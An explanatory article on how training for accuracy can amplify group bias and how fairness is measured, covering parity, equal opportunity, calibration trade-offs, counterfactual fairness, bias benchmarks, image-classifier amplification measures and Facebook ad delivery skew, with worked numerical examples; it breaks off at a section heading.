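# How training an agent on a task amplifies bias, and how its fairness is measured

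## What bias amplification and fairness mean

Bias amplification occurs when training a computer system to do its task well increases a difference in how it treats groups of people. A bank might train a program on old loan records until it predicts repayment accurately, then find that the program turns women down more often than its loan officers did. Algorithmic fairness is the field of computer science that measures such differences and tests ways to reduce them. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (Dehdashtian, He and colleagues, 2024) traces the term "bias amplification" to a 2017 paper by Zhao and colleagues on image recognition. Training can also leave a difference unchanged or reduce it. Which of these has happened depends a good deal on what one measures and what one compares it with.

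In machine learning, an agent is a learned system whose outputs are decisions or actions, such as approving a loan. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) adds that an agent perceives its surroundings and acts to achieve goals. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose what to do in each situation. A reward is a number that scores how desirable an action or its result was.

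In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a reward, and adjusts its policy to earn more reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of its target. The thermostat starts by switching the heater on and off at random and gradually learns to turn it on when the room is cold.

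Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model to fit it for a particular job. Developers routinely fine-tune language models, which generate text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a word. For many jobs, nobody can write a rule that scores answers well, so developers collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. The reward model's score then serves as the reward. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) uses the standard terms for this setup, in which the language model is the agent and the reward model is usually the environment that reacts to it.

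All these methods increase some number, such as accuracy or reward. Unless a developer makes that number account for groups, the agent isn't penalized for a growing difference between them.

### Amplification against a baseline

A disparity is a measured difference between groups in decisions, errors, scores or later outcomes. Bias amplification is then a subtraction:

amplification = disparity after training − disparity in the baseline

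A positive result means the disparity grew, and a negative one means it shrank. The usual baseline is the training data. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) counts a model as amplifying bias when it makes certain predictions for some groups more often than expected from the training data. One can also compare a trained model with the same model before training, a team of agents with a single agent, or an agent with the people it replaced.

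Suppose a lender has 100 applicants in each of two groups. In its training data, 60 applicants in group 1 and 40 in group 2 are qualified (they would repay), a gap of 20 percentage points. Before training, the lender's agent approves 54 people in group 1 and 46 in group 2, a gap of 8 points. After training, it approves 60 and 20, a gap of 40. The loan officers it replaced approved 65 and 20, a gap of 45. The trained agent therefore amplifies the gap by 20 points relative to the training data and by 32 relative to the untrained agent, but reduces it by 5 relative to the loan officers. All three figures are correct, but each means little without its baseline.

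Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, ran into this problem with the image generator Stable Diffusion. They generated pictures of people in 62 occupations, using prompts that didn't mention gender. They then measured how far the share of women was from 50%, both in these pictures and in training pictures whose captions named the occupation. Women made up 10% of the generated engineers and 25% of the engineers in the training pictures, which looks like 15 percentage points of amplification.

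But the captions tended to mention gender when it was unexpected. About 68% of the female mechanics had an explicit gender word in the caption, compared with 30% of the male ones. Engineer captions without gender words are more like the prompts. Among these, women made up 10%, and the apparent amplification disappeared. When the researchers compared only captions that had no gender words and were worded like the prompts, the average amplification across occupations and prompts fell from 12.57 points to 4.35.

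The matched comparison seems the better test of whether training distorted anything, but a user who types "engineer" still sees nine men for every woman.

Measuring against training data has a further limit, which Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, set out. A model that makes no errors has zero amplification by construction, because it reproduces the data exactly. This makes the measure easy to reconcile with accuracy, but it also treats whatever correlations the data contain as the right answer. A lender that faithfully copies a discriminatory record amplifies nothing. For decisions that hand out loans or jobs, Wang and Russakovsky recommend other measures. (Section two of the literature, so to speak, concerns how to count amplification in images, where the original measure tracked how often a gender and an activity occur together.)

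### Three criteria on one example

Most measures of fairness in decisions compare rates between groups. G denotes a person's group, Y = 1 a qualified applicant, and Ŷ = 1 an approval. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) gives the standard forms of three fairness criteria.

Demographic parity holds when both groups have the same approval rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = 2)

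Equal opportunity holds when qualified people have the same approval rate in both groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = 2)

Equalised odds adds the same condition for unqualified people, so that the rate of mistaken approvals, the false positive rate, must match as well:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = 2), for y = 0 and y = 1

For each equation, the gap is the difference between the two sides. Here are all of the invented lender's decisions, before and after it trains the agent for accuracy.

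| | Group 1, before | Group 2, before | Group 1, after | Group 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants approved | 42 of 60 | 28 of 40 | 48 of 60 | 16 of 40 |
| Unqualified applicants approved | 12 of 40 | 18 of 60 | 12 of 40 | 4 of 60 |
| All approvals | 54 | 46 | 60 | 20 |
| Correct decisions | 70 | 70 | 76 | 72 |

Before training, the agent approved 70% of qualified applicants and 30% of unqualified ones in each group. The equal opportunity gap was therefore zero, and equalised odds held. The demographic parity gap was 8 points because a larger share of group 1 was qualified. After training, the demographic parity gap was 40 points. The equal opportunity gap was also 40 points, since the agent approved 80% of qualified applicants in group 1 and 40% in group 2. Equalised odds failed on both conditions, because the false positive rates also differed, at 30% in group 1 and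 about 7% in group 2.

Training for accuracy produced this result because accuracy rose in both groups. Suppose the agent learned to use something correlated with group membership, such as postcode, and became stricter with doubtful applications from group 2. In that group, it now avoids 14 bad loans it would have made before, but also refuses 12 good ones. This is a net gain of two correct decisions, but 12 people who would have repaid no longer get loans.

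Researchers disagree about which gap should matter. Hardt and colleagues make two objections to demographic parity. First, a lender can satisfy it while treating a group carelessly. If the lender approves 40 qualified people from group 1 and 40 people at random from group 2, the approval rates match, but about 24 of those approved from group 2 are unqualified. Second, demographic parity rules out a perfect agent. An agent that approved exactly the qualified applicants would approve 60 from group 1 and 40 from group 2, a gap of 20 points, although it would satisfy equal opportunity and equalised odds. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers demographic parity well suited to hiring and admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions, but hard to justify for predicting crime.

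Equal opportunity also has a weakness, because it relies on Y. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) describes a city that predicts crime from arrest records. Neighbourhoods with more police produce more arrests, so the record of who is a "criminal" already reflects where the police went, and equalising error rates against that record leaves the original unfairness in place. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) points out a limitation of all the group criteria: a system can satisfy them for women and for black people separately and still be unfair to black women.

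### Calibration, and why the criteria conflict

Many agents produce a score before they decide. Calibration holds when a score means the same thing in every group. Of the people with a score of 0.8, about 80% should turn out to be qualified, whichever group they belong to:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = 1) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = 2) = s

Suppose the trained lending agent gives every applicant a score of either 0.8 or 0.3 and approves those with 0.8. Of the people it approves, 48 of 60 in group 1 and 16 of 20 in group 2 are qualified, which is 80% in each group. Of the people it rejects, 12 of 40 in group 1 and 24 of 80 in group 2 are qualified, which is 30% in each group. These rates match the scores, so the agent is perfectly calibrated. Before training, it wasn't, since about 78% of the people it approved in group 1 were qualified, compared with about 61% in group 2. One round of training therefore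 eliminated a 17-point gap in calibration while creating large gaps on the three earlier criteria.

Better engineering could not have avoided this kind of conflict. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) considers three conditions on a score: calibration within each group, the same average score for qualified people in both groups, and the same average score for unqualified people in both groups. It proves that a score can satisfy all three only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, meaning the same share of qualified people. The scores in the example fail the second and third conditions, since qualified applicants average 0.70 in group 1 and 0.50 in group 2, while unqualified applicants average 0.45 and 0.33. The paper also proves that approximately satisfying all three conditions requires nearly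 perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. These results apply to human judgement as well as to algorithms.

Chouldechova reached a closely related result by a route that is easy to check by hand. Let p be the base rate. Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of approved people who are qualified. FPR is the false positive rate, and FNR is the false negative rate, the share of qualified people whom the agent rejects. Among approvals, the ratio of unqualified to qualified people is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Counted from the whole group, the same ratio is FPR × (1 − p) divided by (1 − FNR) × p. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives:

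FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For group 1 this comes to 1.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.30, and for group 2 to 0.667 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.067, which matches the table. We could try to repair the agent by keeping PPV at 80% and raising group 2's approval rate among qualified people to 80%, the same as group 1's. Group 2's false positive rate would then be 13%, still less than half of group 1's 30%. When PPV and FNR are equal across groups, the false positive rates still differ whenever the base rates do, because of the factor p/(1 − p).

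The formula has one loophole. An agent that never approves an unqualified person has a PPV of 100% and a false positive rate of zero in both groups, and it could also reject one fifth of the qualified people in each. Full calibration rules out this case, because 23% of rejected applicants would be qualified in group 1 and 12% in group 2.

The result settled part of a public argument about COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. The tool's defenders replied that its scores were calibrated. Chouldechova showed that both sides could be right. In the Florida data they were arguing over, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a tool that was equally reliable for both groups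 had to have different error rates for each. The result doesn't determine which kind of equality a court should prefer, and Kleinberg and colleagues take no position on it.

### Counterfactual fairness

Group rates leave open whether a given person would have had a different answer as a member of the other group. Kusner and colleagues proposed a criterion for that. Let X stand for what the agent observes about a person, and U for background factors that it doesn't observe. Write Ŷ(G←2) for the decision the person would have received had their group been 2. For someone in group 1, counterfactual fairness requires:

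P(Ŷ(G←1) = y | X = x, G = 1) = P(Ŷ(G←2) = y | X = x, G = 1), for every decision y

Working out what decision a person would have received in a different group takes three steps: infer the background factors from what we know about the person, change the group, then recompute everything the group influences, including the decision.

Their example is a car insurer. Aggressive driving, which the insurer can't observe, makes people more likely to crash and to buy red cars. Members of one racial group also buy more red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that charges extra for red cars therefore overcharges that group without using race. In a simple linear version, adding race to the model fixes the problem, because the model can discount the part of red-car ownership that race explains. Leaving out the protected attribute, the characteristic on which unequal treatment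 is restricted or wrong, therefore doesn't guarantee fairness and can even cause the harm.

The result of the test depends on what changes in the imagined world. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) explains the idea with a loan applicant whose race or gender changes while every other attribute stays constant. That version is easier to picture, but the red-car insurer would pass it, because the price stays the same if the driver's race changes and the car is still red. The insurer fails under Kusner and colleagues' definition, because the car's colour may change along with race.

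Counterfactual fairness, the stronger definition, requires someone to specify a causal model, and the data often can't show which model is correct. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, uses this to rebut a claim that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity. For any predictor that satisfies demographic parity while ignoring counterfactual assumptions, one can construct a causal model that fits the data equally well but under which the predictor is counterfactually unfair.

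### Unequal decisions and stereotyped text

Gallegos and colleagues distinguish allocational harms from representational ones. Allocational harm comes from unequal decisions, as when an agent refuses a loan to someone who would have repaid it. Representational harm comes from what a system's output conveys about a group, through stereotypes, misrepresentation or derogatory language, and it can occur even when no decision is being made. Each type of harm can contribute to the other. For example, a stereotype may shape a decision. Two benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, cover these harms separately, one for each type.

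*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) presents DiscrimEval, a test in which a model makes 70 hypothetical yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a mortgage or make a job offer. The test repeats each decision for people of different ages, races and genders. One version states these attributes outright and has 9,450 questions, while a second signals race and gender through a name.

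The resulting discrimination score is the shift in the log-odds of "yes" relative to a 60-year-old white man. A score of +1.0 would move a 50% chance to 73%. The disparities need not run the way one expects: Claude 2, the 2023 model that Tamkin and colleagues tested, favoured women and non-white people and disfavoured people over 60. Because only the stated attribute or the name changes, the method resembles the constant-attributes test that the red-car insurer passes. It can catch a model that reacts to a name and will miss one that reacts to a postcode. (Later work on hiring and lending agents counts how often such swaps flip a decision, and how often it flips by chance.)

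The questions also have some faults. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that human raters saw only 29 of the 70 scenarios, and it excludes five scenarios as flawed. In two of those five, a "yes" is bad for the person concerned, for example because it permanently suspends their account, and this reverses the meaning of the score.

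In the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ; Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a model reads a short scene about two people from different groups and answers a question about which of them fits a stereotype, such as whether a 78-year-old or a 22-year-old was forgetful. The ambiguous version of the scene doesn't contain the answer, so the correct choice is "unknown". The disambiguated version adds text that supplies the answer.

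BBQ's 58,492 examples cover nine categories, including age, religion and disability. *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025) explains that the benchmark includes disambiguated scenes because a model that always chose "unknown" would otherwise look unbiased whatever it had learned. Researchers still use BBQ, and *MASCRDM* (2026) gives the usual scoring, in which r is the share of a model's answers, excluding "unknown", that match the stereotype. The score on disambiguated scenes is 100 × (2r − 1), which is zero when half of those answers, correct and incorrect together, match the stereotype. The score on ambiguous scenes is the same expression multiplied by the error rate. A model that wrongly names someone in 20% of ambiguous scenes, and picks the stereotyped person in three quarters of those, scores 10.

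Parrish and colleagues built BBQ to detect stereotyping, which includes both reinforcing a belief about a group and applying that belief to a particular person. BBQ doesn't include decisions about loans or job offers, so a bias score near zero is weak evidence about how the same model would make them.

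## Image classifiers that exaggerate the gender patterns in their training data

The 2017 paper that gave bias amplification its name is about photographs. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, trained a model to label what people in pictures were doing, and found that it tied some activities to one gender more tightly than its training pictures did. Women made up 67% of the people cooking in the training set. In the model's labels for new pictures, they made up 84%. (The figures in the paper's abstract, 33% and 68%, are the gaps between women's share and men's.)

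The pictures came from imSitu, a collection in which each photograph is labeled with a verb for the activity and nouns for the roles in it, such as who is cooking and with what tool. After dropping verbs that mostly don't involve people, Zhao and colleagues had 212 verbs and roughly 60,000 pictures. Their model scores a whole description at once, including how well each verb goes with each noun, so it can learn that "cooking" usually goes with "woman" and rely on that when the picture is unclear. A second experiment used COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, with 66 kinds of object in place of verbs.

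Their measure starts from a bias score, which is one gender's share of all the people who appear with a verb or object. For whichever gender has more than half in the training data, amplification is

share in the model's labels − share in the training data

and the overall figure is the average across verbs or objects. It came to 0.050 on imSitu and 0.036 on COCO, or 5.0 and 3.6 percentage points. The averages hide a wide spread. Fewer than half of the verbs (45.75%) showed any amplification, but men's share of the people "serving" fell from 40% to 12%, and "tuning", which was 88% male in training, became entirely male. Verbs that started out more than 70% male or female had an average amplification of 0.072.

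To reduce this amplification, Zhao and colleagues changed how labels were chosen, without retraining the model. For each verb, they required men's share across the whole test set to stay within 5 percentage points of their share in the training data. This corpus-level constraint depends on all the pictures together, so the algorithm works in rounds. It labels each picture separately, adds up the totals for each verb, penalises labels that push men's share out of range, and labels everything again, up to 100 times.

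| Test set | Amplification before | Amplification after | Recognition score before | Recognition score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| imSitu | 0.042 | 0.025 | 24.14% | 24.01% |
| COCO | 0.040 | 0.021 | 45.40% | 45.38% |

The method reduced accuracy very little, but it only partly fixed the problem. On imSitu, the number of verbs out of range fell from 149 to 102, and women's share of cooks fell only from 84% to 80%. The method also needs a large batch of pictures whose gender mix resembles that of the training set.

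### Why making the fewest errors exaggerates a pattern

A classifier doesn't need any faulty reasoning to do this. Take 100 pictures of cooks in which nothing visible reveals the person's gender, and suppose that 67 of the cooks are women. If the classifier labels a share q of the pictures "woman" at random, its expected number of errors is

67 × (1 − q) + 33 × q = 67 − 34q

Copying the training share, with q = 0.67, produces about 44 errors, while labelling everyone a woman produces 33, the minimum. Training that rewards only accuracy therefore pushes the classifier from labelling 67% of people as women to labelling 100%, and all of its errors are men labelled as women.

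Most collections also contain clear pictures. If a fraction a of the cooking pictures is ambiguous and the classifier labels the rest correctly, women's share of its labels is 0.67 + 0.33a. That share reaches 84% when a ≈ 0.52, so about half of the pictures would have to be ambiguous for this mechanism alone to explain the cooking result.

This all-or-nothing version also wrongly predicts the largest jump for activities that are barely more than half female, whereas Zhao and colleagues found larger jumps for lopsided ones. Letting evidence vary in strength fixes this. A blurred face or an apron shifts the odds a little, and the more lopsided the training data, the more evidence it takes to outweigh the pattern in them. Amplification then equals the share of pictures in which the classifier mistakes a man for a woman, minus the share in which it mistakes a woman for a man. These mistakes should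 roughly cancel out when the data are evenly split, and there are no men to mislabel when every cook is a woman, so amplification should be strongest somewhere in between.

On this account, the exaggeration enters when the model turns a probability into a label. A model that gives each unclear cook a 67% chance of being a woman is well calibrated, but a 50% cut-off then labels all of them women. Wang and Russakovsky tested something close to this on the COCO predictions that Zhao and colleagues had released. The model labelled 75.6% of people as men, although men made up 71.2%. Moving the gender cut-off until the two figures agreed reduced average amplification from 0.040 to 0.001, while the corpus-level constraints reduced it to 0.021. Much of the amplification originally reported on COCO therefore seems to have come from the default cut-off.

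The majority-label mechanism doesn't explain every case. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) tested four models that answer questions about images, using 60 pictures of faceless or obscured figures at work for each of 15 occupations. Three of the models almost never mentioned gender when asked only to describe the person's activity. When forced to guess the gender, all four called 88% to 97% of the hairdressers male, although 92% of US hairdressers are women. A classifier that followed the majority in each occupation would have called the hairdressers female. The 92% figure describes the labour force, and the pictures the models trained on may have had a different mix. But measurements of the models' internal activity suggest another cause, since associations with women peaked in the middle layers and faded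 before the output.

### Which label influences which

COCO has about 2.5 times as many men as women, and the 2017 measure doesn't account for this imbalance. Men are 56% of the people pictured with ovens, so the measure treats ovens as a male object. But that is a smaller share than men have in the dataset overall, so ovens are associated with women. The trained model exaggerated this association by predicting even fewer men with ovens, and the measure scored the change as a 0.10 reduction in bias.

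Wang and Russakovsky's other main objection is that the measure doesn't show the direction of the amplification. Men's share of the people with keyboards rose from 70% in the data to 83% in the predictions. The model could have been predicting keyboards because it detected men, or predicting men because it detected keyboards. The first explanation is wrong, because the model reported a keyboard in only 0.20% of the pictures of men, when the true figure was 0.32%. But in pictures that did contain a keyboard, it labelled 78% of people as men, compared with a true 70%. A fix would therefore need to change how the model predicts gender rather than how it detects objects.

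Their directional measure separates the two. Let A be gender and T the activity or object, with a hat for the model's predictions:

Δ(A→T) = P(T̂ = 1 | A = a) − P(T = 1 | A = a)

Δ(T→A) = P(Â = a | T = 1) − P(A = a | T = 1)

The first difference measures how gender affects the activity label, and the second measures how the activity affects the gender label. A difference counts as positive if it strengthens the correlation in the data and negative if it weakens it. The direction of that correlation depends on whether the gender and activity occur together more or less often than they would by chance, P(A = a) × P(T = 1). The final score is the average over all pairs of gender and activity.

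One of their numerical examples, relabelled here as cooking, shows how much this matters. The model identifies everyone's gender correctly.

| | Pictures | Actually cooking | Labelled as cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 90 | 30 | 0 |
| Women | 30 | 20 | 30 |

A third of the men and two thirds of the women in the images are cooking, but the model predicts that none of the men and all of the women are. Men still make up 60% of the actual cooks because the images show many more men than women. The 2017 measure therefore tracks men's share of the cooks, which falls from 60% in the data to zero in the predictions. The result is −0.60, which counts as a large reduction in bias.

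In the directional measure, men and cooking are negatively correlated, because they occur together in 30 of 120 pictures, or 0.25, and the share would be 0.75 × 0.417 = 0.31 if gender and cooking were independent. Men's cooking rate then falls by 0.33, which strengthens the negative correlation and so counts as +0.33. Women's cooking rate rises by 0.33, which also counts as +0.33. The average for A→T is therefore +0.33, and T→A is zero because the gender labels contain no errors.

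Suppose instead that the model gets every activity right but labels 10 of the 30 male cooks as women. A→T is then zero. Women's share of the cooks rises from 0.40 to 0.60, so T→A is +0.20.

Wang and Russakovsky also trained a model on COCO pictures with the people masked out. T→A amplification rose from 0.027 to 0.049, as one would expect if the model relies on surrounding objects when it can't see the person. A→T amplification fell from about zero to slightly below zero. They point out that few applications need to predict gender, and that not predicting it eliminates T→A amplification.

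*BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) adapts the A→T version of the measure from image classification to automated scoring of work by students who are still learning English. It traces amplification to fluent students more often receiving undeserved high scores and English learners more often receiving undeserved low scores.

### Controlled experiments on what drives amplification

Photographs of people vary in too many ways to isolate what causes amplification, so Hall and colleagues built groups artificially. They took standard collections of small images, split the classes at random into "positive" and "negative", and inverted some of the images, like photographic negatives. Inversion served as the protected attribute, and they could set its correlation with the class exactly. At a bias level of 0.3, they inverted 20% of the positive images and 80% of the negative ones. They measured A→T amplification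 and, for most settings, averaged it over 20 trained models. Averaging matters because Wang and Russakovsky had found that models of equal accuracy can differ a good deal in amplification when only the random starting point changes.

Amplification was zero when inversion was uncorrelated with the class, rose as the correlation strengthened, and fell back to zero or below when the correlation was perfect. The error-minimising account predicts this pattern.

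As model capacity increased, amplification fell and then rose again. It was highest in very small or heavily regularised models (those with a strong penalty on large weights) and lowest in models of moderate size. Hall and colleagues suspect that small models can learn only the easy feature, inversion, while large models can learn both features and use inversion to become more confident.

More accurate models weren't reliably fairer. Accuracy kept rising with depth and width, even where amplification also rose. Accuracy was highest at a regularisation strength of 0.00019, but amplification was lowest at 0.00052, so a developer who tuned only for accuracy would not minimise amplification.

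Accuracy improved steadily with more training images, but amplification was low for very small training sets, higher for medium ones and lower again for large ones. With very little data, the models probably overfitted to accidents of the sample and never learned the bias. Overconfidence, meaning that a model's confidence exceeds its accuracy, was only weakly related to amplification. The two rose together in high-capacity models but moved in opposite directions in low-capacity ones.

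Amplification varied greatly over the course of training. It was highest early on, declined as accuracy improved, and rose slightly at the end. In the early stages, the models were already accurate on images from the group usually paired with their class, but very inaccurate on the exceptions. Hall and colleagues thought this was because inversion is easier to recognise than the object in the picture. To check, they swapped the roles, so that the models predicted inversion and the object defined the group. The models then reduced the bias early in training instead of amplifying it.

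A final experiment varied the difficulty directly by blending two pictures, one showing the class and the other the group. When the group picture was faint, the models dampened the bias. As it became more visible than the class picture, amplification rose and eventually turned positive. Of the six factors, this one seems to me the most useful for predicting where models will amplify bias, though it is the hardest to act on. A developer can't choose how recognisable gender is in a photograph, and measuring it may require building a gender classifier, which one would rather not do.

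The experiments covered two classes and two artificial groups, so the exact turning points won't carry over to photographs of people. The advice to measure amplification as well as error when tuning a model's size, regularisation and training time probably still applies, though measuring amplification requires group labels.

### Bias that balanced data can hide

Both measures described so far return zero amplification when men and women appear equally often with every labelled activity. But a dataset balanced this way can contain unlabelled cues. If most of the women cooking wear hairnets and most of the men don't, a model can associate hairnets with women and cooking, even though the labels show no link between gender and activity.

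Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, therefore measure how predictable one label is from another. For the A→T direction of directional predictability amplification (DPA), they train one small "attacker" model to guess the true activity from gender, and another to guess the original model's activity label from gender. Writing D and M for the two attackers' scores,

DPA = (M − D) / (M + D)

Before training the first attacker, they add random errors to the true labels until the labels are as inaccurate as the model's predictions, so that ordinary mistakes aren't counted as bias. For T→A, the attackers guess gender from the activity instead.

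Dividing by the sum keeps the result between −1 and 1 and gives more weight to bias that appears where there was little before. A rise from 0.90 to 0.95 scores about 0.03, while a rise from 0 to 0.05 scores 1. A rise from 0 to 0.001 also scores 1, so high values are hard to interpret without the two underlying scores.

On COCO, T→A amplification was −0.02 when the person was visible and 0.81 when a box covered the person completely. In a balanced selection of the same pictures, covering the person raised it from 0.02 to 0.10, while the two older measures stayed at zero. The model was using unlabelled objects there, such as ski poles. On imSitu, nine standard image models all had A→T values between about −0.002 and 0.004, so modern classifiers show almost no amplification by this measure when the person is visible. But Tokas and colleagues had removed activities in which one gender outnumbered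 the other by three to one or more, and the 2017 study found the most amplification in strongly skewed activities.

In *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026) kept gender-skewed activities in the data and found more amplification. They used the 200 most common imSitu activities and CLIP, a model pretrained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. They measured amplification as how much better an attacker could guess gender from the model's activity labels than from true labels with errors added to match the model's accuracy. Amplification was already 7.12% when CLIP labelled the pictures without any training on imSitu. Training a classifier on top of CLIP raised accuracy from 30.7% to 44.1% and amplification to 8.68%. Most of the amplification was therefore present before training on imSitu, which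 added about 1.6 percentage points.

Their best remedy was to describe each picture by its strongest matches to a list of concepts, such as "a stove", and then train the classifier against an opposing model that predicts gender from the classifier's output. This reduced amplification to 6.29%, below the starting level, with an accuracy of 42.7%.

DPA doesn't suit every case. Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the employer hires 50 men and 25 women. This record is unbiased under the directional measure because both groups have a 25% hiring rate, but biased under DPA because the counts are unequal. DPA may therefore understate the bias that a model trained on the record adds. Tokas and colleagues recommend the directional measure for such data. DPA also gives only a total for each direction, so an increase for women and cooking can cancel out a decrease for men and gardening.

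### Amplification of error gaps

A model can also widen the gap in how *accurately* it treats two groups. Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, analyse this mathematically and use a different baseline: what would happen if each group had its own model. Let R₁ and R₂ be the expected errors on new data for groups 1 and 2. Then

amplification = |R₂ − R₁| with one shared model ÷ |R₂ − R₁| with separate models

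A value above 1 means that sharing a model widens the gap, but it doesn't necessarily make either group worse off. For example, if separate models have errors of 0.10 and 0.12, and a shared model has errors of 0.08 and 0.11, amplification is 1.5 even though both groups' errors fall.

The theory covers ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights, with an added random layer whose width represents the size of a neural network. It gives formulas for each group's error as the data and the model grow large together, and simulations closely match them. Amplification can occur even when the groups are the same size and the data contain no misleading correlations. This can happen if the groups differ in the spread of their features and in how those features relate to the outcome, because the model has to fit both relationships with one set of weights.

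Model size affects amplification most when the number of features is close to the number of training examples. In that range, models with more parameters than examples can amplify the gap severely. When there are more features than examples, amplification peaks in models with as many parameters as examples and stays above 1 in larger models.

Heavy regularisation or very short training keeps the ratio near 1. With longer training, the gap generally widens in models with more parameters than examples and narrows in smaller ones. Hall and colleagues, by contrast, found that amplification was worst early in training. The two results are compatible because the first concerns error gaps in a simplified linear model and the second concerns skewed labels in deep networks. Together, they rule out any general advice to stop training early.

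Training one model on both groups can also reduce the gap in accuracy between them. Subramonian and colleagues coloured handwritten digits red or green at random, then gave 5% of the red training digits and 25% of the green ones the wrong label. A separate model for green digits learned poorly because so many of its labels were wrong. A shared model also learned from the cleaner red examples and did about equally well on both colours. The theory assumes roughly bell-shaped data and a linear network, so its exact thresholds may not hold in other settings.

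### The objection that the data's own disparity passes as acceptable

Zhao and colleagues' constraints aimed for 67% women among cooks, not 50%. Critics can fairly ask why the training data should set the target.

I think the objection is weaker than it sounds for labelling photographs. Each picture has a right answer, and forcing an even split on 100 correctly labelled cooks would mean labelling 17 women as men. If the collection shows too few men cooking, the remedy is to collect different pictures. Measuring against the data separates the bias that training added from the bias that was already there, so a developer knows where to intervene.

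The objection is stronger when there is no right answer. Wang and Russakovsky had a language model fill in missing pronouns in sentences about occupations. The T→A amplification of the model's output was +0.14 when measured against an equal split between "he" and "she" but −0.13 when measured against US labour statistics, and choosing between these baselines is a value judgement.

Using separate models as the baseline doesn't avoid this. In the digit experiment, the baseline gap exists only because one colour had worse labels. If careless record-keeping had caused such a gap between two groups of patients, it would still count as a normal difference in difficulty under this measure, and a shared model with the same gap would score exactly 1.

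Hall and colleagues note that aiming for amplification below zero also has a drawback, because it may mean rejecting qualified members of an advantaged group while accepting similarly qualified members of another, which breaks calibration within groups. But aiming only for zero can leave a great deal of harm in place. When Wang and Russakovsky applied their measure to the COMPAS reoffending scores, they found amplification close to zero at almost every cut-off, despite the racial gap in false positive rates.

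## Ad delivery systems that learn who should see a job or housing advert

An advertiser on Facebook sets which users are eligible to see an advert, and Facebook's delivery system selects among them. The system predicts how likely each user is to click on the advert, and uses that prediction, along with prices, to fill each free slot on a user's screen. As a result, an advert for lumberjack jobs aimed at all adults can reach an audience that is 90% male. Researchers call this ad delivery skew. They measure it against the audience the advertiser asked for or, in most experiments, the audience that a different advert reached with the same settings.

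### How the auction picks a winner

The advertiser uploads the text and image, says who is eligible to see them, picks a goal such as clicks, and sets a daily budget. Whenever a slot opens up, the platform holds an auction among all the adverts for which that user is eligible. It usually sets the bids itself, within the advertiser's budget. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that Meta, Facebook's owner, uses to score each advert:

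total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this user will do what the advertiser wants, and the quality score rates the advert's content. The advert with the highest total value wins.

Suppose a job advert bids $1.00 per click for everyone, and all adverts have a quality score of 0.005. In the first two auctions below, the system predicts that 2.0% of men and 1.5% of women will click on the job advert. The rival advert, for a game, also bids $1.00 and has a predicted click rate of 1.7% for everyone. In the last two auctions, all predicted click rates are 2.0%, but the rival is a clothes shop that bids $0.80 for men and $1.60 for women.

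| Rival | User | Job advert's total value | Rival's total value | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game | Man | 1.00 × 0.020 + 0.005 = 0.025 | 1.00 × 0.017 + 0.005 = 0.022 | Job advert |
| Game | Woman | 1.00 × 0.015 + 0.005 = 0.020 | 1.00 × 0.017 + 0.005 = 0.022 | Game |
| Clothes shop | Man | 1.00 × 0.020 + 0.005 = 0.025 | 0.80 × 0.020 + 0.005 = 0.021 | Job advert |
| Clothes shop | Woman | 1.00 × 0.020 + 0.005 = 0.025 | 1.60 × 0.020 + 0.005 = 0.037 | Clothes shop |

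Only men see the job advert in either case. When it competes with the advert for the game, a difference of half a percentage point in predicted click rate is enough to cause this, because an auction has one winner however close the scores are. An image classifier similarly exaggerates a pattern when it labels every cook whose gender is unclear a woman. Real auctions have many rivals whose bids vary, so women's share of the job advert's audience would usually shrink but not fall to zero.

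The two causes are hard to tell apart from one advert's audience. Researchers can separate these causes by running two different job adverts at the same time, with the same budget and eligible users. The clothes shop's bids affect both adverts equally, so if one reaches mostly men and the other mostly women, the difference must come from how the system treats the adverts' content.

### When women cost more to reach

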